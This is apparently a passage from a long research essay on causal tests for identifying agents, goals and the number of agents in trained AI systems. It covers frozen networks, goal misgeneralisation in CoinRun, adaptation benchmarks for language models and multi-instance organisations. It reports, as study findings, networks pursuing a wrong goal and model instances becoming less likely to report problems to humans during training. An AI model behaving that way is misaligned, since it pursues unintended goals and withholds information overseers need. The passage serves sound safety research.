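Randomising the actions matters because a measurement can be correlated with an action without being affected by it. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding a hidden signal that influenced both the program's actions and 12 irrelevant measurements. A method that selected measurements by their correlation with the actions wrongly included 8.5 of the 12 on average. Its accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.92 without the hidden signal and 0.40 with it. Interventional Boundary Discovery, which randomises the actions, scored between 0.93 and 0.95 in every condition because a hidden signal can't influence random actions.

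Liu and colleagues tried the method in 12 settings based on six simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk or reach for a target. They added between 6 and 100 irrelevant measurements and compared the results with an "oracle", a program that received only the relevant ones. Their method matched the oracle's total reward in 11 of the 12 settings. In a reaching task with 50 irrelevant measurements, a program that used every measurement scored 12, the oracle scored 925, and a program that used the method's selection scored 929. The largest shortfall was in a task of spinning an object with a finger, where the program that used the method's selection scored 587 and the oracle scored 775.

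These results show that randomised interventions can reliably and efficiently find a causal boundary in a simulated system. But this boundary separates what a program can influence from what it can't, and finding it requires knowing in advance which variables are the program's actions. The adaptation test is meant to identify those variables. Liu and colleagues also assume that the experimenter can override the actions, which is easy in a simulation but needs safety precautions on a physical robot.

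In the mouse's world, the method would replace the mouse's choices with random ones and find that its position changes. It would find the same for the clockwork toy that always goes right, which ends up on the right in 75% of runs when left alone and in 50% when its choices are random. The toy influences its position as much as the mouse does, so we can't tell from this result whether either of them would choose differently if the cheese moved. In the mechanised graph, the method finds the arrows out of a choice, but the adaptation test also needs the arrows into the rule behind that choice.

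Researchers can also look for boundaries without intervening, for example by searching recordings for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once we know the values of these variables, the inside gives no further information about the outside. For the mouse, the blanket would consist of what it senses and what it does. The toy has a similar blanket around its gears, so this approach could show where the toy ends but not that it differs from the mouse. Kenton and colleagues rely on experimental data throughout and leave the discovery of agents from observations alone to future work.

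Nobody appears to have published a run of the full adaptation test on a trained system. Kenton and colleagues worked through all their examples on paper, and Ånestrand's thesis analyses the causal structure of two learning algorithms without running experiments on either.

A small version of the experiment seems feasible. Liu and colleagues trained each program for 300,000 steps and repeated the training five times. Checking one arrow with a single cut would require four conditions: the original task, the task with a changed reward, and two more that keep the same difference in reward but make the reward independent of the program's actions. Five repetitions of each would make 20 training runs, or 6 million steps. Liu and colleagues' main comparison took more than 300 runs.

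## Is a trained network an agent, or only the network together with its training?

In the small experiment just described, the experimenter runs a new round of training for every change to the reward. If the experimenter instead trained a program once, froze its weights and then changed the reward, most programs would not respond. The adaptation test can therefore give one answer for a network and another for the network together with its training.

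### The thermostat and its designers

Kenton and colleagues accept both answers. Their simplest case is a thermostat that turns on a heater when a room gets too cold. If someone replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But if the designers had known about the new machine, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the designers and their work does adapt, so it counts as an agent.

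They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose a network learns on the mouse's original ice and its weights then stop changing. After the cheese moves, this frozen policy still goes right, like the clockwork toy. A new copy trained in the altered world learns to go left, because the training process adapts to the change.

The reasoning goes back to Dennett's idea that agents are moved by reasons. A thermostat turns on the heater in a cold room because this warms the room. That reason moved the designers when they chose the wiring, but it has no further effect on the device. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

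Many readers find this verdict odd, partly because it makes agency depend on history. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is not an agent, but if an engineer had carved an identical rock to block the pipe, the rock and the engineer together would be an agent. Likewise, two networks with identical weights could differ in status if one came from training and the other from a random number generator.

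The verdict also relies on a process that may have ended. If the factory has closed and the designers have died, no change to the heater can produce a different thermostat. An experimenter can often rerun the training of a piece of software, but can only guess what the designers of an old thermostat would have done. It is easier to accept the outer system as an agent when it is still running, as when a company retrains its recommender every week.

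The most practical objection to counting a network as an agent only together with its training is that the trained network is the part that acts. A chess program with fixed weights can beat any human, and its opponent should assume that it will try to win. Its training would have produced a different program under different rules. That explains why it plays as it does, but the opponent can't use it to predict what this program will do if the rules change tomorrow.

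### Three frozen networks

One reader of the paper tested the verdict on three frozen networks of increasing ability. In the first two cases, the network moves through a world of three squares, and the cheese is always on the left during training.

- The simplest network always goes left. When the cheese moves to the right, it still goes left.
- A more capable network sees the squares and goes to wherever the cheese is. It trained only with cheese on the left, but it generalised correctly, so it goes right when the cheese is there.
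- The most capable is a language model that controls a character in a simulated world. Someone weakens gravity in the simulation. The model notices, reasons about the change and moves differently, although its weights stay the same.

Most people would probably call the last network an agent, and many would say the same of the second. But all three have frozen weights, so a rule that frozen policies are never agents would exclude them all.

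The full test separates the second network from the third. If an experimenter records which way the second network goes, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese, the network fails the purpose check for the same reason as the mouse that never learns about the ice. It keeps following the cheese even when its choice no longer affects where it lands, so the choice counts as a chance variable.

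If the graph includes the sight of the cheese, the result is the same for a different reason. Moving the cheese leaves the network's rule unchanged, as it does for the mouse that can see the cheese before it sets off, so the experimenter has to make the floor reverse every move instead. A mouse that learned about the floor would start heading away from the cheese, but the frozen network would keep heading towards it and miss every time. The network can track a target, but it can't learn that the effects of its actions have changed. Kenton and colleagues' definition concerns how a system responds when its actions influence the world differently, so excluding this network is reasonable even though it looks purposeful.

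The table shows how each network does if nobody retrains it. The last row adapts the language-model case to the squares.

| Frozen network | Responds when the cheese moves? | Stops responding when its moves have no effect? | Label for its move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | no | nothing to stop | chance |
| Goes towards the cheese it sees | yes | no | chance |
| Learns during the run what its moves do | yes | yes, if it finds out and breaks ties consistently | decision |

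If the experimenter retrains the networks after each change, all three moves can count as decisions.

The label for the last network depends on what the modeller takes its decision mechanism to be. If the mechanism is the set of weights that training produced, no change to the world can affect it. If it is the way the model currently responds, after everything it has seen in this session, changes to the world do affect it. Researchers call this effect in-context learning, because the model learns from its context, meaning its current input, while its weights stay the same.

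### A fixed program that counts as an agent

Kenton and colleagues' own bandit example favours the second reading. The lever program keeps the same lever after a win and switches after a loss. Its code never changes, but the test still labels its pull a decision.

Suppose that a network with frozen weights can see its previous pull and the result, and that its weights implement the same instruction. It will pull each lever exactly as often as the program does under every intervention. The test uses only these frequencies, so it must also label the network's pull a decision. The weights correspond to the program's code, and the context to the outcome of the first round.

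One could object that the network only applies a fixed rule to a longer input. But the same is true of the lever program, and there is no agent in either under Ånestrand's alternative model, in which the fixed instruction is the mechanism. Supporters of the objection may not want to extend it to brains, but if a brain follows unchanging physical laws, a sufficiently detailed rule applied to everything the brain has ever sensed would never change either.

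The more consistent reading is that the claim that frozen policies are not agents applies only to networks that carry nothing useful from one round to the next. Kenton and colleagues leave room for this reading, since they say only that a learned policy won't "in general" be an agent.

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adopt a version of this definition and agree that a thermostat cannot adapt. But they say language models have "contextual" adaptation, because the models adjust to a conversation while their parameters stay fixed. They rank this below the adaptation of a robotic gripper that updates its parameters after failed grasps, and below that of humans, who can abandon a strategy altogether.

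### When the network and its training have different goals

Including or excluding the training can also change which goal the test finds. The best-known evidence comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and avoids obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then froze the networks and put the coin in random places. The networks still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

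Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In another experiment, they trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels, the resulting networks were much more likely to go for it. Training did respond to the coin, so the adaptation test would find that the coin was the goal if it were applied to the network together with its training. If it were applied to a frozen network, the test would probably find no agent, and hence no goal, because the CoinRun networks had no memory of earlier moments.

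But someone watching a frozen network would say that it was trying to reach the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues support this by applying Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agent and device descriptions to routes through a small grid. A policy that always went to the goal's old location scored above 99.9% for being an agent. A policy that had memorised a route, and moved randomly elsewhere, scored 7%. The adaptation test would miss this real difference because both policies are frozen.

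A network that learns in context can have a goal of its own under the adaptation test. Suppose that in the lever game a light flashes exactly when a lever pays. A network trained there might learn to keep the same lever after a flash and switch after no flash. An engineer then freezes its weights and rewires the light to flash 20% of the time for lever A and 80% for lever B, while lever A still pays 80% of the time and lever B 20%.

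The frozen network's chance of pulling lever A in the second round falls from 80% to 20%, and its chance of being paid in that round falls from 68% to 32%. If the engineer swaps the payoffs but leaves the light alone, the network's pulls don't change. The network therefore has the light as its utility when it is tested without retraining. If the engineer instead trains a new network after each change, and the network can see its winnings, it learns to pull the lever that pays, however the light behaves, so the system that includes training has the payment as its utility.

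Both answers are valid. An analyst should include the training to learn what it rewards, but leave it out to learn what a deployed network will pursue. A safety analysis that finds the intended goal in the network together with its training could therefore be right about the training but wrong about the network.

Later work has concentrated on making the two goals agree. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that networks trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to find coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reported that an agent could learn the right goal if it continued learning in the altered levels, even without information about reward there. The deployed system in that experiment was therefore no longer frozen.

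Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place. Suppose a network is trained to find cheese in mazes, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in all but 1% of them. A network that always runs to the corner loses at most 1% of the possible reward. If training stops at any policy whose reward is within 2% of the best possible, it may well stop at this one. They prove that a policy with the wrong goal that training would accept always exists when the share of mazes that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates.

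Their remedy is to train the network to minimise its regret on the mazes where that regret is largest. An adversary that chooses the mazes will keep putting the cheese far from the corner until the network goes to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy can see the whole maze and is within 2% of the best by this standard, it is also within 2% of the best on any mix of mazes from the same set. In their experiments, methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary training, but sometimes still produced networks with the wrong goal. The proof also assumes that engineers can train on the mazes that reveal a wrong goal and can reward the right behaviour there.

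The result also matters for the adaptation test. An experimenter who moves the cheese in only 1% of training mazes might see no change in the trained network and conclude that training doesn't select for reaching the cheese.

### What fixed-weight models do when the world changes

Two studies from 2026 measured how well language models with fixed weights cope when their surroundings change. This is the response that the adaptation test is meant to detect, though neither study was designed as such a test.

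Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied models that complete computer tasks by typing commands. Their software found a solution to a task and identified an assumption it relied on, such as being able to save files in a certain folder. It then broke the assumption, for example by making the folder read-only, but left the instructions and grading unchanged. It kept an altered task only if the old solution failed and a revised one worked. The models weren't told about the change. Singh and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task, and the table shows results for a set of 140 task pairs.

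| Model | Success on original tasks | Success on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Average of all seven | 84.1% | 53.4% |

At most 2.7% of successful attempts avoided the altered part of the environment, so nearly every success on an altered task shows a model changing its approach with no change to its weights. The drop from 84% to 53% is weaker evidence of how often everyday changes would make these models fail, because Singh and colleagues chose changes that broke a working strategy.

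Failures often came after a model had noticed the problem. In about 80% of attempts, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something had changed. GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 47.1%. When Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instructions, the models recovered on average 72% of the performance they had lost.

Training also influenced how well a model later adapted to altered tasks without further training. Singh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 ordinary tasks. Its success rate rose from 36% to 57% on original tasks but only from 7% to 11% on altered ones. When they replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions, success on new altered tasks rose to 28%, and success on original tasks stayed about the same.

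*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes the rule of a task partway through, without notice. A model sees a series of cases, such as situations in a hospital or a bank, and chooses one of four actions for each. A hidden rule determines which action is best, and the model can try to work it out by testing cases of its own. When the rule changes, one factor that mattered is replaced by another, and a second factor starts to have the opposite effect.

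Wang and colleagues scored eight models on a scale where random choices earn 0 and perfect choices earn 100. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67, and GPT-6 Sol scored 62. Six models did clearly better than chance before the change, then lost an average of 27 points immediately after it. By the end they had recovered part of the loss, but each was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level. Their scores would have had no reason to recover if they had kept using their old rules, so these models partly adapted. In 36% of the relevant episodes, a model gave the same description of the rule before and after the change.

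When Wang and colleagues required a minimum number of tests, the models tried an average of 54 different cases instead of 34, but their scores fell slightly. The models did much better when they could keep the results of earlier cases in view, which suggests that they struggled to choose informative tests.

Neither experiment completes the adaptation test, because the model's actions still affect the outcome in all the main comparisons. The test also needs a version in which every action earns the same score. Changes to the hidden rule should then stop affecting the model's choices. If the choices still changed with the rule, the model would fail the purpose check, as the network that follows the cheese does.

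A model that fails to adapt may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures of goal-directedness, including Kenton and colleagues' definition, don't separate these two explanations. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's skills allow − random result).

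Testing a model's skills separately gives an estimate of the best result it could achieve. In one task, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, after measuring them with an unreliable ruler. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 18 cm, and it actually builds 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3, because it gained 2 of the possible 3 cm over a random tower.

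Every model that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most performed worse than their skills allowed, and telling one of them to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The study measures how fully a model uses its skills for a goal given in the prompt, not whether it would change its approach if the world worked differently, so a high score wouldn't establish agency under the adaptation test. But because models can underuse their skills, a weak response to a changed world isn't always evidence of inability.

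### Inherited agency and proper agents

In the exchange with Ryan Carey about reflexes, Everitt suggested separating systems that inherit their agency from "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Thermostats and reflexes inherit their agency, whereas humans are proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt thought an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify, and described the idea as only half developed.

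An experimenter could distinguish inherited agency from proper agency by running the adaptation test twice, once letting the creation process respond to each change and once holding it fixed. A system that adapts only in the first version has inherited agency, while one that also adapts in the second is a proper agent, at least for the changes tried. By this standard, it doesn't matter that training gave a language model its ability to learn in context, just as it doesn't matter that evolution gave humans theirs.

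MacDermott and colleagues use a finer classification from Dennett, which sorts agents by how they adapt.

- Darwinian agents adapt by evolution. Individuals may never change, but the population does.
- Skinnerian agents adapt by experience, repeating whatever has worked. The lever program is a very simple example.
- Popperian agents adapt by planning, which lets them reject a bad option without trying it.
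- Gregorian agents adapt by learning from others, through language and culture.

MacDermott and colleagues place language models at the Gregorian level because people can teach them things in a prompt and because they learn a great deal from human writing during training. Learning from a prompt happens with the weights fixed, so it can make the model itself a proper agent, whereas learning from human writing during training changes the weights and so is part of creating the model.

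Singh and colleagues' results give some idea of the first kind of learning. The models did much better when someone described the change to them than when they had to discover it, so by this measure they learned better from others than from experience.

Some researchers require more than adaptation. *Critique of Agent Model* (2026) argues that genuine agency requires a system to have its own goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning, and that engineers can't supply these through software built around it. Miehling and colleagues require a system to choose its own means to a goal, but it need not choose the goal. If GPT-5.5 found another way to finish a task after a folder became read-only, that would meet their standard and count as proper agency in Everitt's sense. It would not meet the standard in *Critique of Agent Model*, because the goal came from the person who set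 the task.

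## How many agents does the test count in one system?

A system can contain several parts that adapt, such as a program that picks moves and another that scores them, or a robot working alongside a person. After Algorithm 2 finds the decisions and utilities in such a system, it must determine which of them belong to the same agent.

### Grouping by terminal arrows

Algorithm 2 counts agents using only the terminal arrows. It puts two variables in the same group if a chain of terminal arrows, pointing in any direction, links their mechanisms, and it counts each group as one agent. The mouse that wants both cheese and warmth has one choice and two utilities. Terminal arrows run from both utilities' mechanisms to the same decision rule, so all three variables form one group. The program whose moves a human can override has two choices and one reward. The reward links the choices, so these three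 variables also form one group.

The test counts two agents in a mouse with two unconnected goals. Suppose the mouse looks for cheese in the morning and a nest in the evening, and where it looks for one doesn't affect whether it finds the other. Moving the cheese changes only the morning rule, and moving the nests changes only the evening rule, so the terminal arrows form two separate groups. Two mice, one that only forages and one that only nests, would respond the same way to every intervention, which is why the separability assumption excludes such cases.

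Now suppose that a long morning run leaves the mouse too tired to reach the best nest. A change in the nests can then give it a reason to run less. This adds a terminal arrow that joins the two groups, so the count drops to one. Tiredness may have only a slight effect on an ordinary day, but the experimenter can exaggerate it. The test counts connected sets of goals, which need not match the number of bodies.

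### An actor and a critic

In the actor-critic system behind Christiano's objection, A is the actor's action, Q is the critic's list of predicted rewards and R is the actual reward. Kenton and colleagues give the actor the utility Y = Q(A), the reward predicted for the action it picked. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction is accurate.

Suppose that the actions are pulls of the two levers, where lever A gives a reward of 1 80% of the time and lever B 20%. The critic's best predictions are 0.8 and 0.2, so the actor pulls lever A. The average squared error is 0.16. An experimenter then changes one mechanism at a time, always holding the other part's rule fixed:

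- Swapping the payoffs doesn't change what the actor does, because the critic still predicts 0.8 for lever A. There is no arrow from the reward mechanism to the actor's rule.
- Swapping the payoffs does change the critic's rule, because the average error would otherwise rise to 0.52. This arrow is not terminal. It disappears once the critic's utility no longer depends on the reward.
- Reversing the actor's utility, so that it gains from low predictions, makes the actor switch to lever B. This arrow is terminal.
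- Reversing the critic's utility, so that it gains from errors, makes the critic change its predictions. This arrow is also terminal.

The terminal arrows link the action to the predicted reward and the critic's predictions to their accuracy. No terminal arrow joins the two pairs, so the test counts two agents. Neither agent's goal is the reward itself. If the payoffs change and both parts can adapt, the critic revises its predictions and the actor follows them to lever B, provided the actor tries both levers often enough for the critic to learn about each.

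A modeller who records only the action, the state and the reward gets a simpler graph. Changing the payoffs appears to change the actor's rule directly, because the graph leaves out the critic. The test finds one agent, which chooses an action to get reward. The graph behind Christiano's objection also has one agent, but that agent is the critic, and the action is wrongly modelled as a chance variable.

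| Graph | Decisions | Utilities | Agents | Incentive to influence the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's example | predictions | accuracy | 1 | none found |
| Fine-grained | action, predictions | predicted reward, accuracy | 2 | single-agent rule doesn't apply |
| Coarse-grained | action | reward | 1 | found |

Kenton and colleagues accept the last two graphs as accurate descriptions of the same system. The coarse one is currently more useful for safety analysis because it shows the influence on the reward. They say that an incentive rule for several agents would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic, and they leave developing one to future work.

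Roman Leventov, who wrote a long critique of the paper, argued that a single agent is the better model even when the critic is included. Leventov drew a graph of the one-step actor-critic algorithm from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. In this graph the action is still a decision, but the critic's estimate is part of the mechanism behind that decision, alongside the actor's rule.

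This fits the textbook algorithm well, because its critic's estimates affect the world only through training, which uses them to adjust the actor. Treating whatever carries over between rounds as a mechanism also favours Leventov's model, since the critic's learned estimates carry over. Kenton and colleagues' graph instead represents the critic's predictions as events within a round.

The two-agent graph is still useful if someone can change the critic separately. Suppose a fault makes the critic always predict 0.9 for lever B. The actor then pulls lever B and wins 20% of the time. In the single-agent model, the agent's decision rule has gone wrong. The two-agent model places the fault more precisely, in the critic, because the actor is still choosing the best lever by its own utility.

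### A human and a robot with one goal

Kenton and colleagues describe two systems in which they think Algorithm 1 draws the right mechanised graph but Algorithm 2 gives the wrong labels. The first is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies under the older name in its title. A human knows what they want, and a robot has to work it out by watching the human. They share a utility that depends on what the human wants and what they both do.

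For example, a person wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability, and presses a red or a blue button. A robot sees which button was pressed and brings a drink. Each gets 1 if the drink is the one the person wanted and 0 otherwise. They always score 1 if the person presses red for tea and blue for coffee, and the robot brings tea when it sees red and coffee when it sees blue.

Suppose an experimenter changes the utility so that both get 1 for the *wrong* drink. The person does best by swapping the buttons if the robot's rule stays fixed, and the robot does best by swapping the drinks if the person's rule stays fixed. The arrows to their two rules are both terminal and come from the same utility mechanism, so Algorithm 2 puts the person and the robot in one group. In Kenton and colleagues' version, where the human and the robot each move twice, the algorithm assigns all four decisions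 to one agent.

Counting the person and the robot as one agent has some mathematical justification. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the best pair of policies can be found by imagining a single coordinator who sees what both players can see and gives each of them a policy. But real players have no coordinator. Using blue for tea works as well as using red, and if the person adopts one code and the robot the other, every drink is wrong, which would not happen with a single agent.

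Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition on memory called sufficient recall might separate the two players. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows between its own decision rules form no loops. This condition is weaker than perfect recall, which requires an agent to know, at every decision, all its earlier choices and everything it knew when it made them.

In the drinks example, the best way to use the buttons depends on how the robot reads them, and the best way to read them depends on how the person uses them, so the two dependencies form a loop. A person who fetched their own drink would remember which one they wanted, so their choice wouldn't depend on any code and no loop would form. A loop within a group could therefore be a sign that the group contains more than one agent. Hammond and colleagues show that every agent with perfect recall has sufficient recall, but an agent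 can have sufficient recall without perfect recall, so this repair to the test would still allow an agent to forget things that don't matter.

The repair would also count some individuals as two agents. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) describes a player called Bob who must submit a move in advance and then confirm it on the day of the game. If the two moves differ, he loses. Bob can't remember his first move when he makes the second. The best rule for each move depends on the rule for the other, which creates a loop, so the repair would count Bob as two agents.

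Even with the repair, the test would still count other pairs as one agent. If the robot could see which drink the person wanted, it would no longer need to know how the person used the buttons. The loop would disappear, and the test would again count the person and the robot as one agent.

These errors may be unavoidable. Fox and colleagues and *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) both note that game theorists can represent a team with a common goal and limited communication as one agent with imperfect recall. The same mathematics then describes both the team and a forgetful individual. Splitting every group that contains a loop amounts to assuming that no individual ever forgets anything important.

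### An agent the test misses

In the other failure, an agent's decision affects its utility only by changing another agent's policy. Suppose the floor is not icy and a photographer wants pictures of the mouse in the left-hand square. Before each run, the photographer hides the cheese on one side, and the mouse sets off without seeing it. The mouse learns from earlier runs where the cheese usually is, so always hiding it on the left will draw the mouse to the left.

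The photographer's choice of hiding place affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, and the mouse's choice affects whether the photographer gets a picture. In any single run, the hiding place has no effect on the picture, because the mouse can't see the cheese before it chooses. The object-level graph therefore has no path from the photographer's decision to the photographer's utility.

Suppose the photographer now wants pictures of the mouse on the right. A sensible photographer would start hiding the cheese there. But when Algorithm 1 checks for this response, it holds the mouse's rule fixed. If the mouse always goes left, the photographer gets no picture wherever the cheese is. Every hiding place is equally good, so a photographer who breaks ties in a fixed order doesn't change the hiding place. Algorithm 1 therefore draws no arrow from the picture's mechanism to the photographer's rule,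 and Algorithm 2 labels both the hiding place and the picture as chance variables, leaving the mouse as the only agent.

Holding other rules fixed was useful in the job market, but here it removes the only influence the photographer has. Kenton and colleagues note that their assumptions of optimal play and fixed tie-breaking exclude agents who plan around the effect of their own rule on others. They leave open which agents learn to plan this way and how Algorithm 2 could recognise them.

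Philosophers disagree about the related question of how an agent's own decisions should affect what it expects to happen. Choosing a certain action might show that someone is a certain type of person, which might change how they think others see them. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses mechanised graphs to distinguish the main theories of how much this should matter. A test that recognised photographers would need to allow for agents that reason in more than one of these ways.

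### Does merging variables preserve agents?

Merging variables makes the test easier to run, but it can change the count. In the forum discussion of the paper, one of its authors conjectured that coarse-graining would preserve whether a system contains any agents, but not how many. They gave the actor-critic system as an example where the number changes, and said they had no results yet.

The number of agents the test counts in one system can depend on which variables the modeller records. Suppose a diner chooses a starter and a dessert, and their enjoyment of the meal is the sum of their enjoyment of each dish. If the modeller records total enjoyment, that variable links the two choices, and the test counts one agent. If the modeller records only which dishes arrive, each choice responds to its own dish, and the test counts two.

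Jørgensen and colleagues prove that proper merging can't create a non-trivial agent, which supports one direction of the claim that agency survives coarse-graining. But coarse-graining can make an agent disappear. Suppose an engineer freezes the critic so that it always predicts 0.8 for lever A and 0.2 for lever B. In the detailed graph, the actor is still an agent, because it would pull the other lever if the predictions changed. The coarse graph has only the action, the state and the reward, and swapping the payoffs there has no effect on the actor, so the test finds no agent.

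The coarse graph leaves out both the predicted reward and everything that leads to it, so nothing in the graph matters to the actor. The conjecture must therefore at least require that the coarse variables include the agent's utility or something on the path to it. Kenton and colleagues make a more cautious claim than the forum comment does, that coarse-graining may affect whether the test discovers agents.

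Jørgensen and colleagues address the harder question of when it is useful to model several agents as one. They use causal abstraction, which checks whether a simpler causal model agrees with a more detailed one about the effects of interventions. They apply it to the actor-critic system and to voting, where they compare how far different voting methods turn the voters into a collective agent. In the lever example, the single-agent description is accurate while the critic keeps learning. Once the critic is frozen, the description wrongly predicts a switch to lever B.

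### Copies of a language model with one reward

The same questions arise when several copies of a language model work together. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to work as an organisation, with one instance acting as chief executive and hiring up to eight others as specialists. All the instances use the same weights, share files and communicate through a message board. Training adds up the organisation's rewards and reinforces every instance's output equally, without estimating what each contributed.

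The grouping rule suggests that the adaptation test would count one agent in such a system if the training were included, because terminal arrows would run from one reward to every instance's decisions. If engineers retrained the organisation with a reward for short programs instead of working ones, for example, the chief executive and the specialists would probably all change their behaviour to increase the same total reward.

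Using separate weights wouldn't change this. *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* (2026) describes systems in which each role has its own weights, but training adjusts all of them to increase one outcome reward. The shared reward links the roles, just as the shared utility links the person and the robot.

The table shows what the rule implies for nine instances, assuming "separate rewards" means that training reinforces each instance only for its own results.

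| | One reward for the team | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | one agent | one or nine, depending on how the modeller draws the rules |
| Separate weights | one agent | nine agents |

The count is uncertain in this case because mechanised graphs give every variable its own mechanism, but here one set of weights governs the actions of all nine instances. If the modeller draws a single mechanism for those actions, all nine rewards have arrows to it and the test finds one agent with nine goals. If the modeller gives each instance's role its own mechanism, the test finds nine agents.

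Fox and colleagues allow several decisions to share a rule. Their example is a driver who passes two identical exits and can't remember whether they have already passed one. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4 and taking neither is worth 1. A driver who always does the same thing gets at most 1, but one who takes each exit they reach with probability 1/3 averages 4/3. Copies of a model that receive identical inputs are in a similar position, since they can't plan to act differently from each other. *Avalon-M1* avoids this by giving each specialist a different role description.

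Sharing weights also makes it hard to hold eight instances fixed while the ninth adapts, as Algorithm 1 requires. An experimenter would have to freeze eight copies and train only the ninth. Zarov and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi K2.5, another language model, did something similar. They froze the subagents and trained only the instance that directs them, because training was unstable and it was hard to tell which instance deserved credit. In that system the subagents' rules don't respond to the reward during training, so the test would probably find one agent, the directing instance, which uses the others as tools.

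The memory-based repair doesn't settle how many agents there are either. The instances in *Avalon-M1* work at the same time and see new messages only at their next turn. If they had separate weights, the best rule for each would depend on the others' rules, and the resulting loops would split the team into separate agents. With shared weights there is only one rule, so no loop can form between rules. Fox and colleagues note that the definition of sufficient recall assumes that each rule governs a single decision, so it doesn't cover this case.

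*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, imagines a model that starts seventeen instances of itself to improve a computer network, and asks whether they are one agent or seventeen. It counts each coherent bundle of beliefs and desires as one agent. The grouping step in Algorithm 2 considers only desires, so it would merge instances that share a goal even if they had learned very different things during the task. *How to Count AIs* also warns that instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. The adaptation test could help tell such instances apart, because an experimenter can change one possible goal at a time and see which instances respond.

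The count affects what a safety evaluator should examine. Zarov and colleagues found that their instances almost always refused to take harmful actions, but became less likely during training to report problems to humans in two of three test scenarios. They suspect this is because training never rewarded such reports, though their experiments don't isolate the cause. If the organisation is one agent pursuing a total reward, an evaluator would need to test both whether each instance refuses harmful requests and whether information reaches people outside the organisation when reporting it earns no reward.

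## Does the answer depend on which variables are chosen?

Leaving a variable out of the graph made the test count one diner as two agents, and made it stop counting an actor with a frozen critic as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that the labels "decision", "utility" and "chance" have meaning only relative to the modeller's choice of variables, which they call a frame. If the frame omits a utility but includes its direct causes, the algorithms label those causes as utilities. If it omits a decision but includes its direct effects, they label those effects as decisions.

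### Three models of a thermometer

In Kenton and colleagues' example, a designer draws a blueprint (B), which determines what kind of thermometer (T) the workshop builds. The thermometer determines whether the reading is correct (C). The graph B → T → C has the same shape as the mouse graph.

Suppose a modeller records all three variables (the blueprint, the thermometer and whether the reading is correct). If the workshop starts reading the numbers on blueprints as centimetres instead of inches, a designer who knows this will write different numbers. The designer will also draw a different scale if people switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The rule for choosing the blueprint therefore responds to both of the other mechanisms. Only the arrow from the correct reading's mechanism is terminal, because the designer would have no reason to care how the workshop reads blueprints if the thermometer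 made no difference to whether the reading was correct. The test labels the blueprint a decision, the correct reading a utility and the thermometer a chance variable.

If a modeller records only the thermometer and the reading, the test labels the thermometer a decision and the correct reading its goal, because the workshop makes a slightly different thermometer after a switch to Fahrenheit. A modeller who records the blueprint and the thermometer but not the reading will find that the designer draws blueprints to get a particular kind of thermometer, so the thermometer is the utility in that graph.

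Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction, because the thermometer's mechanism stands for something different in each graph. When the graph includes the blueprint, the mechanism is how the workshop turns blueprints into thermometers, which a change of temperature scale doesn't affect. When the graph omits the blueprint, the mechanism is whatever determines which thermometer gets made, including the designer's work. Each description also makes sense in ordinary language, since somebody did decide to make this kind of thermometer to get correct readings.

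But that somebody is not the thermometer. A decision label shows where a choice appears among the recorded variables, but it doesn't identify who made the choice. In the graph without the blueprint, the mechanism that determines T includes both the designer and the workshop.

### Every subset of the mouse's variables

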